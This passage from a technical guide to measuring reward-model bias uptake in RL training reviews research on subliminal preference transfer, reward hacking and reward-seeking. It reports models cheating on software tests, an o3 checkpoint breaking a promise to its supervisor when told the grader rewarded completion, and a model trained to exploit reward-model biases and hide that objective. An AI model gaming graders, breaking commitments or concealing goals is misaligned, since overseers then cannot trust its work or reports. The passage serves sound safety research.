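The percentage scale compresses changes near 0% and 100%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore compares rates by their log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 50% to 67%. Log-odds also suit the predictions in the previous section, where the log-odds of the bias rise linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Log-odds exaggerate noise when the bias is very rare, so a plot should show the percentages too.

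Højmark and colleagues also discard garbled answers and answers without a valid solution. This is reasonable, but the write-up should include the share of answers discarded. If training makes unbiased answers more likely to be garbled, the bias rate among the remaining answers rises even if the number of biased answers doesn't increase.

### Twin runs with opposite preferences

Kim and Choi's study of subliminal reinforcement learning is a good example of how to separate a faint bias from drift. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait. Earlier work had shown it in models trained on another model's text, and Kim and Choi asked whether a judge's scores alone could transfer a trait.

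The policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or lists of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model with a preference for one animal. The researchers gave it that preference through a system prompt ("You love elephants") or through fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list. A list that broke the format rules, for example by containing the animal's name, got the lowest reward in its group.

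Each run had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts, but with a judge that preferred a different animal. The researchers tracked a margin $B$, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 test items. They defined transfer as half the difference between the twins' changes:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{first}} - \Delta B_{\text{second}}\big)$$

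Here $\Delta B_{\text{first}}$ is the change under the judge that prefers the first animal. Any movement common to both runs cancels. Three of their results, averaged over eight pairs of runs, show why this matters:

| Policy, judge, text and animals | Change in $B$, judge prefers first animal | Change in $B$, judge prefers second animal | Shared drift | Transfer $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted, numbers, sloth–lemur | −0.595 | −0.772 | −0.683 | +0.089 |
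| Llama, fine-tuned, words, otter–beaver | −0.096 | −0.139 | −0.117 | +0.022 |
| Qwen, prompted, words, warbler–slug | +0.109 | −0.028 | +0.041 | +0.068 |

In the first row, the judge's preference for sloths pulled the policy toward them. The policy still moved away from sloths, but its twin moved away further. A single run, without the twin for comparison, would have suggested that the preference had the opposite effect.

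Two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations. The researchers excluded two because the starting policy too rarely produced valid lists, and trained 8 to 28 pairs of runs for each of the other 46. After 80 steps, 17 combinations showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among them. All 17 moved in the judge's direction, and six used only numbers. An eighteenth narrowly missed this threshold but met the study's looser 10% criterion. In the remaining combinations, transfer may have been absent or too small to detect.

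The effects were small. The average $S$ across the 18 combinations was 0.035, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between twins. The drift common to both twins varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as this signal.

Compared with a control that has no planted preference, a twin with the opposite preference doubles the difference between the runs, but it doesn't show which preference moved. Kim and Choi checked this by scoring all twelve animal names in some of the trained policies. In one combination, the warbler's name became more likely while the other eleven became less likely. In another, the tiger's name became less likely and the elephant's barely changed relative to the others. For the coffee-machine bias, a twin rewarded for a rival brand would give the most sensitive comparison, and a third run with no bonus would show how far the preference for each brand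 had moved.

The researchers also checked whether the lists hinted at the animals despite the format rules. In one combination, 13–18% of lists in the first 16 steps contained words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which suggest a slug. The judge that preferred slugs scored these lists higher. The other 17 results held without that combination.

### Changing only the planted strength

Kim and Choi also varied the strength of the preference directly. They had both judges score every list and split the reward into two parts. The shared part $c$ is the average of the two scores, and $s$ is half the difference between the run's own judge and the other judge. They then trained on

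$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 reproduces the original reward. Setting it to 0 gives both twins the same reward, and setting it to 2 doubles the difference between them. The researchers tried these three values in two combinations, with eight pairs of runs each:

| Transfer $S$ after 80 steps | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned judge, words, sloth–lemur | −0.034 | +0.073 | +0.118 |
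| Llama, prompted judge, numbers, sloth–lemur | +0.004 | +0.089 | +0.045 |

This is a direct dose-response curve for planted strength at a fixed number of steps. Removing the difference between the judges eliminated the transfer in both combinations (p = 0.023 and 0.031), though the policies still moved about as far from their starting point. This is strong evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer.

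The shape of the curve is much less certain. Doubling the difference increased transfer in one combination and reduced it in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Since $s$ accounts for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, GRPO's standardization should hardly weaken the doubled signal, so a simple linear account predicts roughly twice the transfer. The word result is a little below that and the number result well below it, but three points with eight pairs each can't distinguish a straight line from a plateau.

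The preference spread even when the policy moved little. When the researchers subtracted the starting model's own score from the reward, the policy moved only about a sixth as far in KL, but all eight pairs still moved in the judge's direction. Transfer in the number combination fell from +0.089 to +0.043, and this drop was not statistically significant.

### Why a preference transfers or fails

It may seem odd that scores for lists of numbers can change a preference between animals. The explanation begins with a single GRPO step, in which each answer $i$ becomes more or less likely according to its standardized reward $A_i$. Because the answers share the policy's parameters with everything else it writes, this also changes the animal margin:

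$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\,k_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $k_i$ measures how much more likely answer $i$ becomes when the policy moves in the direction that raises $B$. Subtracting the twin's update gives the change in transfer:

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i \frac{A_i^{\text{first}} - A_i^{\text{second}}}{2}\;k_i$$

The judges must therefore disagree about which lists are better, and the lists the first judge prefers must have a high $k_i$. Kim and Choi call the disagreement *emission* and its alignment with the policy *absorption*.

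Emission was almost universal. With invented words, judges tended to prefer strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal shifted the judge's preference toward larger or smaller values, regardless of the animal's real size. Changing the system prompt from loving an animal to hating it left most of these shifts in place, so they seem to come largely from the animal's name being in the prompt.

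Absorption varied much more. In some combinations it was negative, meaning that a judge's preference for one animal initially pushed the policy toward the other. Across 35 combinations, the average absorption over eight versions of each judge had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer, which is useful but far too weak to predict a single run. The sum of the predicted pushes over all 80 steps had the right sign in only 55 of 102 pairs, about what guessing would achieve.

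The prediction fails because $k_i$ changes as the policy trains. Recalculating it at saved checkpoints and using the policy's actual updates gave the correct direction of change in 59 of 60 intervals. The account therefore explains how transfer builds up but can't reliably forecast it from the starting model. A rule based on initial absorption was 57% accurate at predicting which combinations would show transfer, while always predicting no transfer was 61% accurate.

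### Checkpoint spacing and the number of runs

Kim and Choi scored their policies at steps 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 and 80. Transfer in the first eight steps was unrelated to the final result. A pair's outcome mostly formed between steps 24 and 48. By step 48, a pair's deviation from its group's average correlated at 0.74 with its final deviation.

Scoring only the last checkpoint can also be misleading. In one combination, the researchers extended training to 160 steps at a constant learning rate. Transfer peaked at about +0.100 near step 48 and fell to +0.018 by the end. Their main runs reduced the learning rate to zero at step 80, which ended training before much of that decline could happen.

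Some effects changed direction during training. The researchers repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, using 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve combinations. Six combinations showed transfer at step 80, but in two of those the policy moved against the judge's preference. In one of these two, the policy followed the judge at steps 8 and 16 but reversed by step 64, so researchers who scored only one checkpoint could have reported either result, depending on which they chose.

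When the onset of a planted bias is unknown, the safest plan is to save checkpoints at regular intervals, score a few of them, and then score more around the steps where the bias rate rises. If the rate passes 50% between checkpoints at steps 48 and 64, the onset step t50 is known only to within 16 steps.

The number of runs matters as much as the spacing. Within a given pair of animals, 96–98% of the variation in transfer came from the random seed. For a study of $n$ pairs, the smallest average effect that it has an 80% chance of detecting is about $2.8/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. The median standard deviation between pairs was 0.046 for Llama and 0.018 for Qwen, which gives:

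| Pairs of runs | Smallest detectable $S$, Llama | Smallest detectable $S$, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.046 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

Kim and Choi conclude that a single pair provides almost no information about a combination, and that a result needs at least eight pairs. A brand bonus that adds 25 percentage points would take far fewer runs to detect. Locating its onset or comparing the shapes of two curves could still take many runs, because the timing also varies between seeds.

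### From a shifted margin to a changed answer

Few of these shifts appeared in the policies' answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers to questions about the animals in twelve combinations. In two of them, the share of direct answers in which the policy chose the judge's animal rose, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

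Part of the reason is that the shifts are small. If the policy is equally likely to choose either of two animals, a 7% change in the odds changes the probability of choosing one of them by only 1.7 percentage points. If the policy already strongly prefers one animal, the same change in odds changes the probability even less.

The wording of the answer also mattered. In the number experiments with Llama, the sloth–lemur combination had about twice the transfer of warbler–slug, yet only warbler–slug changed the sampled choice. The warbler–slug shift reached the capitalized singular form of the name ("Warbler"), which policies use in direct answers, while that form barely moved in the sloth–lemur combination. An experimenter who plants a brand bias should therefore compute the margin for several natural ways of naming the brand.

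Scoring sampled answers also requires separating refusals from choices. Between 22% and 25% of the starting models' answers were refusals that named both animals, such as a statement that the model had no preference between warblers and slugs. Counting the first animal mentioned would have scored these refusals as choices. In one combination, training changed the order of the names but not the share of direct answers that chose either animal, so this method would have produced a false effect.

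### When the judge is a different model

In all the results so far, the judge was a version of the policy's own starting model. Kim and Choi then used Qwen to judge Llama and Llama to judge Qwen, and no combination showed established transfer. They also tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families on eight combinations that had shown transfer before. None of these 16 tests met the criterion either.

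The new judges had the preferences and expressed them in their scores. This emission was present in 45 of 46 combinations when the judge came from the other family, and the policies still changed during training. But the new judges favoured different lists from the original judge. On the same lists, a new judge's preference signal had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the original judge's. The new judges therefore rarely favoured the lists that would have changed this particular policy.

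Average transfer across all 46 combinations was 0.016 with the original judges and 0.002 with judges from the other family. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.001 to 0.005, so a very small effect remains possible. The 8B judges from the policy's own family didn't do better, which suggests that a shared family is not enough. These tests changed more than the judge's size, so they don't isolate the effect of reward-model size.

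This protection probably doesn't extend to visible biases. A judge that favours a brand name gives higher scores to answers that contain it, whatever model the judge is built on, so the policy can learn to use the name without sharing the judge's internal associations.

### One learned bias or a general habit of pleasing the grader

A policy may name the coffee-machine brand more often because training reinforced that one habit, or because it learned more broadly to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The uptake curve would be the same in both cases, but the policy's behavior would differ if the reward changed or if it learned of another bias it could exploit.

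One way to tell them apart is to test biases that training never rewarded. Sheshadri and colleagues did this when they replicated a model Anthropic had built for an auditing exercise. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, then used DPO to favour answers that exploited as many applicable biases as possible. They excluded five biases from the DPO stage by filtering out examples in which those biases applied or appeared.

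A language-model judge scored each saved stage of the model on five trained biases and the five held-out ones. The model exploited both groups more after DPO, and the rates stayed high after further training that taught it to hide its objective. Separate habits can't easily explain the rise on held-out biases, since DPO had not rewarded them. However, the model had already seen documents about those biases, so it may have learned to act on everything in the documents, which is narrower than learning to work out what any grader rewards.

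A follow-up test supports this caution. The researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new bias. The article attributed the bias either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. Llama followed the bias only slightly more often when it was attributed to a reward model, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In a version built on Anthropic's Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

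Errors in classifying the training data may also have affected the held-out test. When the researchers replaced DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias applied but the answer didn't show it. Fine-tuning on those examples would teach the model to avoid the bias. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so an example where neither answer shows the bias does less harm.

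Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested the broader habit more directly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), contrasts this with a narrow trick for getting reward, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped. A model can learn such a trick without considering the grader.

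Their method also uses twin models, two copies trained on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies shows how far the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. Changing only the belief about the grader had not worked in early tests, because models inferred that other people shared the grader's preference.

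The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. Differences between users, company leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool that it needed to finish the work:

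| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward task completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat on software tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

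The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. A small gap could therefore mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb the documents. Large gaps are more informative, particularly because the same documents produced different gaps at different checkpoints.

Experimenters could use this method on a policy that has taken up the coffee-machine bias. They would give one copy text in which the grader prefers the planted brand and users prefer a rival, and give the other copy text in which those preferences are reversed. If the policy has learned a narrow habit, the two copies should name the planted brand about equally often. If it has become reward-seeking, the second copy should switch to the rival. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether reward-seeking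 grows along with the bias or appears later.

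## Checking whether uptake levels off

An uptake curve can look flat because the measurement is too imprecise to show a rise. Before training, experimenters should decide how small a change counts as flat, and over how much extra optimization. One workable rule is that uptake has levelled off if the 95% interval for the change in bias rate over a doubling of training steps lies entirely within ±3 percentage points. At a bias rate of 30%, 500 answers per checkpoint give an interval of about ±5.7 points around the observed change, which is too wide to meet this rule. Meeting it takes at least 1,800 answers per checkpoint, and more if the observed change isn't zero.

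An increase from 98% to 99.5% also counts as flat under this rule, even though the odds of the bias rise from 49 to 199. Few users would notice the difference, but training is still strengthening the bias.

### Four causes and the runs that separate them

The bias rate can't exceed 100%, and its ceiling is lower if the bias never appears on some prompts. For example, if 30% of the prompts were about kitchens, and a policy named the coffee-machine brand in every answer to those prompts and nowhere else, its bias rate would level off at 30%.

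A KL penalty can stop the rise earlier, at the point where any further gain in the bonus would be offset by an equal increase in the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. If the penalty caused the plateau, weakening the penalty should restart the rise.

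Biased answers may also stop receiving higher rewards than others. For example, a judge may give its top mark to every answer in a GRPO group. A reward model can stop scoring biased answers higher when developers retrain it on new comparisons.

Finally, the curve may flatten only because training is ending. If the learning rate falls to zero at the last step, uptake levels off near the end even if it would have kept rising with more training.

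| Cause of the flat curve | Further run from the saved policy | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training ended | Same settings, constant learning rate, twice as many steps | The bias rate rises |
| The KL penalty balances the bonus | Half the penalty weight | The bias rate rises to a new plateau |
| The reward no longer separates answers | Same penalty, with larger groups or a judge that gives finer marks | The bias rate rises |
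| The bias rate is at its ceiling | Any of the above | The bias rate stays where it is |

Experimenters should first extend the run without changing anything else, because a rise in uptake after any other change could just be the effect of more training. They should also extend the control policy's run by the same amount, since restarting the optimizer can itself shift a policy.

Suppose the brand rate has climbed from 2% to 30% and stayed there through an extended run. If the penalty is holding the rate at 30%, the odds of the bias have grown by a factor of 21. In the ideal model, halving the penalty weight squares that factor and raises the plateau to 90%. If the policy already names the brand in every kitchen answer and never elsewhere, the rate stays at 30% after the weight is halved. Bias rates for individual prompts would reveal this second case without another run, because nearly all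 of them would be close to 0% or 100%.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes weakening the penalty in stages, by dividing its weight by $i$ in round $i$ of training and keeping the original reference policy. This worked better than a fixed weight, but resetting the reference policy each round worked better still, although both methods have the same optimal policy if every round converges. The researchers measured performance and planted no bias, but their result suggests that a real run may not reach its theoretical endpoint. A brand rate that rose to 70% instead of the predicted 90% would therefore still suggest that the penalty had been limiting uptake.

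Other evidence on penalty weights comes from runs that also had no planted bias. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty weight in GRPO training on mathematics delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially lower, which is consistent with the penalty setting the level of the plateau. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared public versions of an image generator trained to match its prompts. The version trained without a penalty produced correct images 58.1% of the time, against 68.5% for the main version, which had a penalty. This doesn't show that removing a penalty lowers the plateau, because the two training runs may have differed in other ways, such as length. For the same reason, the further run should change only one setting.

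### A check on whether the penalty set the plateau

If a KL penalty alone set the plateau, the log-odds of the bias should have risen by the same amount, $b/\beta$, on every prompt. Experimenters can check this from saved answers without more training.

Bhatnagar ran this check on the main image generator, measuring correct images instead of a planted bias. Across 398 prompts with 32 images each, the log-odds of a correct image rose by 1.80 on average. The rise varied between prompts, with 69% of that variation left unexplained by sampling noise, and it was larger on prompts where the original model did badly. The trained model reached an overall accuracy of 68.0%, while a uniform shift predicted 61.5% and the formula for GRPO's resting point predicted 49.9%, so neither formula accounts for where this model ended up. Bhatnagar points out that the training departed from the theory by applying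 its penalty at each step of image generation, using a graded reward and stopping before the optimum.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested that GRPO formula on a small language model. One training pass through a set of school mathematics problems raised average success on test problems from 21% to 37.5%. Among a few randomly chosen problems, the success rate quickly reached 100% on some and oscillated on others. It barely improved on problems that the model never solved at the start. On average, success rates moved closer to their predicted resting points and then stopped getting closer.

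The penalty can't explain an average as low as 37.5%. With the penalty's weight at 0.1, the formula adds at least 20 to the log-odds of success, so even a problem with a starting success rate of 0.1% should end near 100%. The average is more likely low because some problems started with a success rate of zero and the run ended early. An average uptake curve could flatten at a similar level for the same reasons.

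### A policy that reached the ceiling

The clearest plateau for a biased reward model comes from Hahm and colleagues, who made the biased answers better than the unbiased ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that about half its answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you" were helpful and repeatedly used the word "AI", while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and omitted the word. The resulting policy used the word in 42.4% of answers to prompts with the phrase and in 11.8% of answers to other prompts.

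GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the better answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. Twenty human annotators produced a similar imbalance on 993 prompts, 36.05% against 1.31%, so the pattern wasn't specific to GPT-4.1.

The reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of matched pairs. PPO raised the bias rate on 500 test prompts from 0.194 to 1.00. DPO also raised it to 1.00, and best-of-n raised it from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 16.

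Under PPO and DPO, the bias rate levelled off because it had reached 100%. Under PPO, the KL penalty could hardly have stopped it sooner, because the penalty's weight was 0.001 and the word's value, measured on matched pairs, was 0.61 points, about 600 times as much.

The best-of-n rate had probably not levelled off. When the researchers built a similar policy from Llama-3.1-8B, the bias rate was 24.4%, 38.6%, 55.4%, 66.4% and 78.2% for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling n from 8 to 16 still added almost 12 points.

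The climb to 100% is little evidence of how far a weak planted bias would spread if it weren't tied to answer quality. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.89 over the policy's own answers, so the word "AI" alone had a planted strength of about 0.16. But the policy's answers with "AI" scored 8.48 points higher on average than its other answers, a gap of 2.2 standard deviations. Most of that gap came from the better quality that the researchers had tied to the word.

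### Ordinary policies trained against a biased reward model

The test closest to a planted bias used policies whose answers containing "AI" were no better than their other answers. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 ordinary conversations, then used best-of-n with an outside reward model to check whether the bias was linked to quality. As n rose from 4 to 16, the bias rate fell from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama.

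They then trained a new reward model from each of these models on the biased preference pairs from the engineered policy, and ran PPO. A policy's win rate is how often GPT-4.1 prefers its answers to the starting policy's, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Bias rate before PPO | Bias rate at the checkpoint with the best win rate | Growth in the odds of the bias | Rank correlation of bias rate and win rate |
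|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 21.4% | 2.5 times | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 15.0% | 1.4 times | 0.663 |

These rises are much smaller than the engineered policy's rise to 100%. If each rate comes from 500 answers, as in the main experiment, the 95% intervals are about 11.4 ± 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.0 ± 4.2 points for Llama. The Llama interval includes zero, so that rise could be due to chance. General drift might also explain part of either rise, since the best-of-n check can't replace a PPO run against a reward model trained on unbiased pairs.

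Two points per run aren't enough to show that uptake levels off. The checkpoint with the best win rate may not be the last one, and the bias may have kept growing after it. The correlation of 0.943 suggests that Qwen's best checkpoint was also close to its highest bias rate, but a run's highest rate can come at the end, while the rate is still rising. Llama's correlation is too weak to suggest even that its best checkpoint was close to its highest bias rate.

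If either curve was flat, the KL penalty is an unlikely cause. With the main experiment's penalty weight of 0.001, the penalty would hold Qwen at 21.4% only if the word were worth just 0.0009 points in the ideal model. The researchers did not report matched-pair scores for these two reward models, but the reward model trained on the same pairs for the engineered policy scored the word at 0.61 points. More likely, training stopped early or the policy almost never used the word on most prompts. Training for twice as many steps with the same settings and recording bias rates by prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

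### Best-of-n against a judge that always prefers the bias

Hahm and colleagues also trained a policy without the "can you" condition, so that about half of its answers to any prompt were good ones containing "AI". A reward model trained in the same way then selected the best of n answers. If it always chose a biased answer when one was available, the bias rate would follow the formula $1-(1-p_0)^n$ from the section on expected curves. The measured rate rose more slowly:

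| n | Measured | Always chooses the bias, same starting rate on every prompt | Always chooses the bias, starting rates vary | Usually chooses the bias, same starting rate on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 97.2% | nearly 100% | 97.0% | 96.3% |

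Differences between prompts alone can explain the shortfall. Suppose half the prompts start at a bias rate of 20% and half at 70%. The average is 45%, and if every prompt started at that rate, the rate at n = 4 would be 91%. But the low prompts reach only 59%, and the high ones, limited by the 100% ceiling, reach 99%, so the average is 79%. At n = 2, the shortfall from this effect equals the variance of the starting rates, so a shortfall of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between prompts. The column for varying rates assumes that spread and a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

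An imperfect preference explains the data about equally well. The last column assumes that every prompt starts at 45.4%, that the reward model picks the biased answer in 90% of pairs with one biased and one unbiased answer, and that scores within each kind are normally distributed. Both columns are fitted to the measured rate at n = 2 and stay within 2 points of the measurements at larger n. With 500 answers, the margin of error at n = 8 is about 2 points, so the curve can't distinguish between the two explanations.

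Experimenters could sample perhaps 100 answers to each prompt to measure how much starting rates vary, and use the scores to measure how often a biased answer beats an unbiased one to the same prompt. Separating the two matters when the curve flattens. If only prompts with low starting rates are holding the average down, a larger n will eventually raise uptake on those prompts too, unless they never produce the bias.

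### Changing the data or the reward model

To test how much biased data is needed to produce a bias, Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the better answer contained "AI" into an ordinary preference dataset, at 0%, 3% or 5% of the mixture. Under best-of-n, the bias rate began to grow at 5% and reached levels similar to those with the original biased dataset, where such pairs made up 41%. The effect of adding biased data had therefore largely levelled off by 5%, but this doesn't establish whether further optimization would raise the bias rate.

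The engineered policy's bias rate still grew with n when the four outside reward models mentioned earlier replaced the biased one. These models preferred the version with "AI" in only 12.9% to 30.3% of matched pairs, but each scored the policy's own biased answers more than one standard deviation higher on average than its unbiased ones. The preference pairs also help to explain why the bias rate rose when biased answers were slightly better but not when quality was about equal. In the slightly better case, 22.56% of pairs had "AI" only in the better answer and 0.66% only in the worse one. With about equal quality, the figures were 5.74% and 9.21%.

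Three methods for making reward models more robust gave mixed results. InfoRM tries to discard information that doesn't help to predict which answer people prefer. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts, so that a feature such as a keyword appears more evenly among better and worse answers. The researchers trained all three on the biased data and used them with the engineered policy:

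| Reward model | Prefers "AI" in matched pairs | Average lead of the policy's biased answers, in standard deviations | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate reached under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 2.2 | 1.00 | not given as a number |
| WARM | 96.8% | 2.2 | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 2.3 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The similar leads help explain why bias rates rose almost identically under best-of-n with the three robust models, but they make the PPO results harder to explain. InfoRM preferred "AI" more consistently than the standard reward model, yet the policy trained with it had the lowest peak bias rate. If these runs used the same KL weight of 0.001, the penalty would be far too weak to hold the rate at 0.59.

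Uptake may therefore have still been rising, only more slowly, when it reached its peak of 0.59. Hahm and colleagues describe the robust reward models as slowing the rise in some PPO runs without fully preventing it. The low win rates for InfoRM and RRM support this reading, since those policies had also improved less in quality. Training with both methods for longer would show whether they lower the plateau or only delay it.

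Uptake slowed in a similar way when Hahm and colleagues repeatedly retrained the reward model. In each round, they took the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts and added the resulting pairs to the dataset. They then trained a new reward model and restarted PPO from the original policy. The bias rate rose toward 1.00 in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth. The win rate also grew more slowly in the fifth round.

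The researchers attribute the change to the new pairs. By then the best policy used "AI" in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained the word. Such pairs rose from 3.12% of the dataset in the first round to 64.52% in the fifth, while pairs with "AI" only in the better answer fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. But the dataset had tripled, so the number of pairs favouring the word grew from about 2,100 to 2,600. The reward model may have changed because the added pairs trained it to judge quality among answers that all contained the word.

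A slowdown like this could occur when a reward stops distinguishing biased answers from others. To confirm this cause, experimenters would run the matched-pair test on the fifth reward model. If its preference for "AI" had nearly vanished, they could continue PPO with a small explicit bonus for the word. If uptake then rose again, that would show that the policy could still take up the bias and that the reward had been limiting uptake.

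## Checking whether uptake accelerates

Every S-shaped curve gets steeper on its way to the middle, even if the bonus and the training settings never change. A bias rate can therefore go from 5% to 12% and then to 27% over equal stretches of training without real acceleration. To find real acceleration, experimenters have to check whether the bias grows faster than it would under a constant bonus.

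### Plotting log-odds instead of percentages

If every 100 steps multiply the odds of the bias by the same factor, its log-odds rise in a straight line. Here are two invented runs for the coffee-machine bias, both of which go from 2% to 50% in 400 steps:

| Step | Steady run: bias rate | Steady run: log-odds | Late-rising run: bias rate | Late-rising run: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −3.89 | 2% | −3.89 |
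| 100 | 5% | −2.94 | 2.7% | −3.58 |
| 200 | 12% | −1.99 | 4.3% | −3.10 |
| 300 | 27% | −0.99 | 9.3% | −2.28 |
| 400 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The steady run gains 3, 7, 15 and 23 percentage points over successive intervals, but its log-odds rise by about 1 each time. The late-rising run gains 0.31 in log-odds over the first 100 steps and 2.28 over the last 100, so its log-odds curve bends upward.

An upward bend isn't enough to show real acceleration. In GRPO, the growth equation of Rad and colleagues implies that the log-odds $z$ of a bias with a bonus of $b$ points rise at the rate

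$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{b\,p(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the bias rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.02 at a bias rate of 2% and 0.25 at 50%. With $\sigma$ fixed, a constant bonus therefore raises the log-odds almost 13 times as fast at 50% as at 2%. The late-rising run in the table follows this equation exactly.

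A stricter test divides the gain in log-odds between neighbouring checkpoints by the average of $p(1-p)/\sigma$ over the same steps. The result measures how strongly training pushes the model toward the bias. If this push stays constant, the bonus explains the growth. If a run went from 2% to 2.1%, 2.4%, 4% and 50%, the push would have to be about 12 times as strong in the last 100 steps as in the first 100. The steady run is slowing down by this test, since its push falls to about a seventh of its starting strength.

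Early checkpoints need large samples. To distinguish 2% from 2.7% with 95% confidence, experimenters need about 3,600 answers per checkpoint.

A plot of log-odds against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ shows whether the bias is growing faster than the policy's other changes. In the ideal model described earlier, this plot is a straight line whose slope depends on the planted strength. Suppose the late-rising run had moved 0.2, 1.25, 5.2 and 30 nats from the reference policy at its four later checkpoints. Its log-odds would have risen by about 0.7 per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ throughout. The late surge would mean the whole policy was moving faster, perhaps because the learning rate had risen. If the KL had been 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats instead, the line would bend upward on this plot too.

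### How a bias could speed up its own growth

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training against a checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The log-odds of $q$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a(1-a)\Big[(s_W - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_W - s_C\rVert^2\Big]$$

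Each $s$ is the direction in which moving the policy's parameters makes one kind of answer more likely: wrong but accepted ($W$), correct ($C$) or rejected ($R$). The first term in the brackets can have either sign, and it's negative if learning to give correct answers also makes accepted errors less likely relative to correct ones. The term with $q$ is never negative, and it grows as errors become more common.

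This allows a tipping point. If the first term were −0.1 and the squared length were 1, errors would become less common while they made up less than 10% of accepted answers and more common above that. The directions change during training, so the equation describes only the current step and doesn't show that growth will continue.

Prompts can also reinforce one another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Under GRPO, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when every question had a different accepted wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all 64 had the same one. In a related experiment, they gave each question a separate copy of the model, and the effect of sharing a wrong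 answer disappeared.

A brand bonus that applies to every prompt resembles the error that all 64 questions shared, because what the policy learns on one prompt also earns the bonus on others. If the bonus applies to only a few prompts, training on the rest could counteract what the policy learns from it. The experiment used a model with about 100,000 parameters and two-digit answers, so it shows a possible cause of acceleration but not how strong it would be in a language model.

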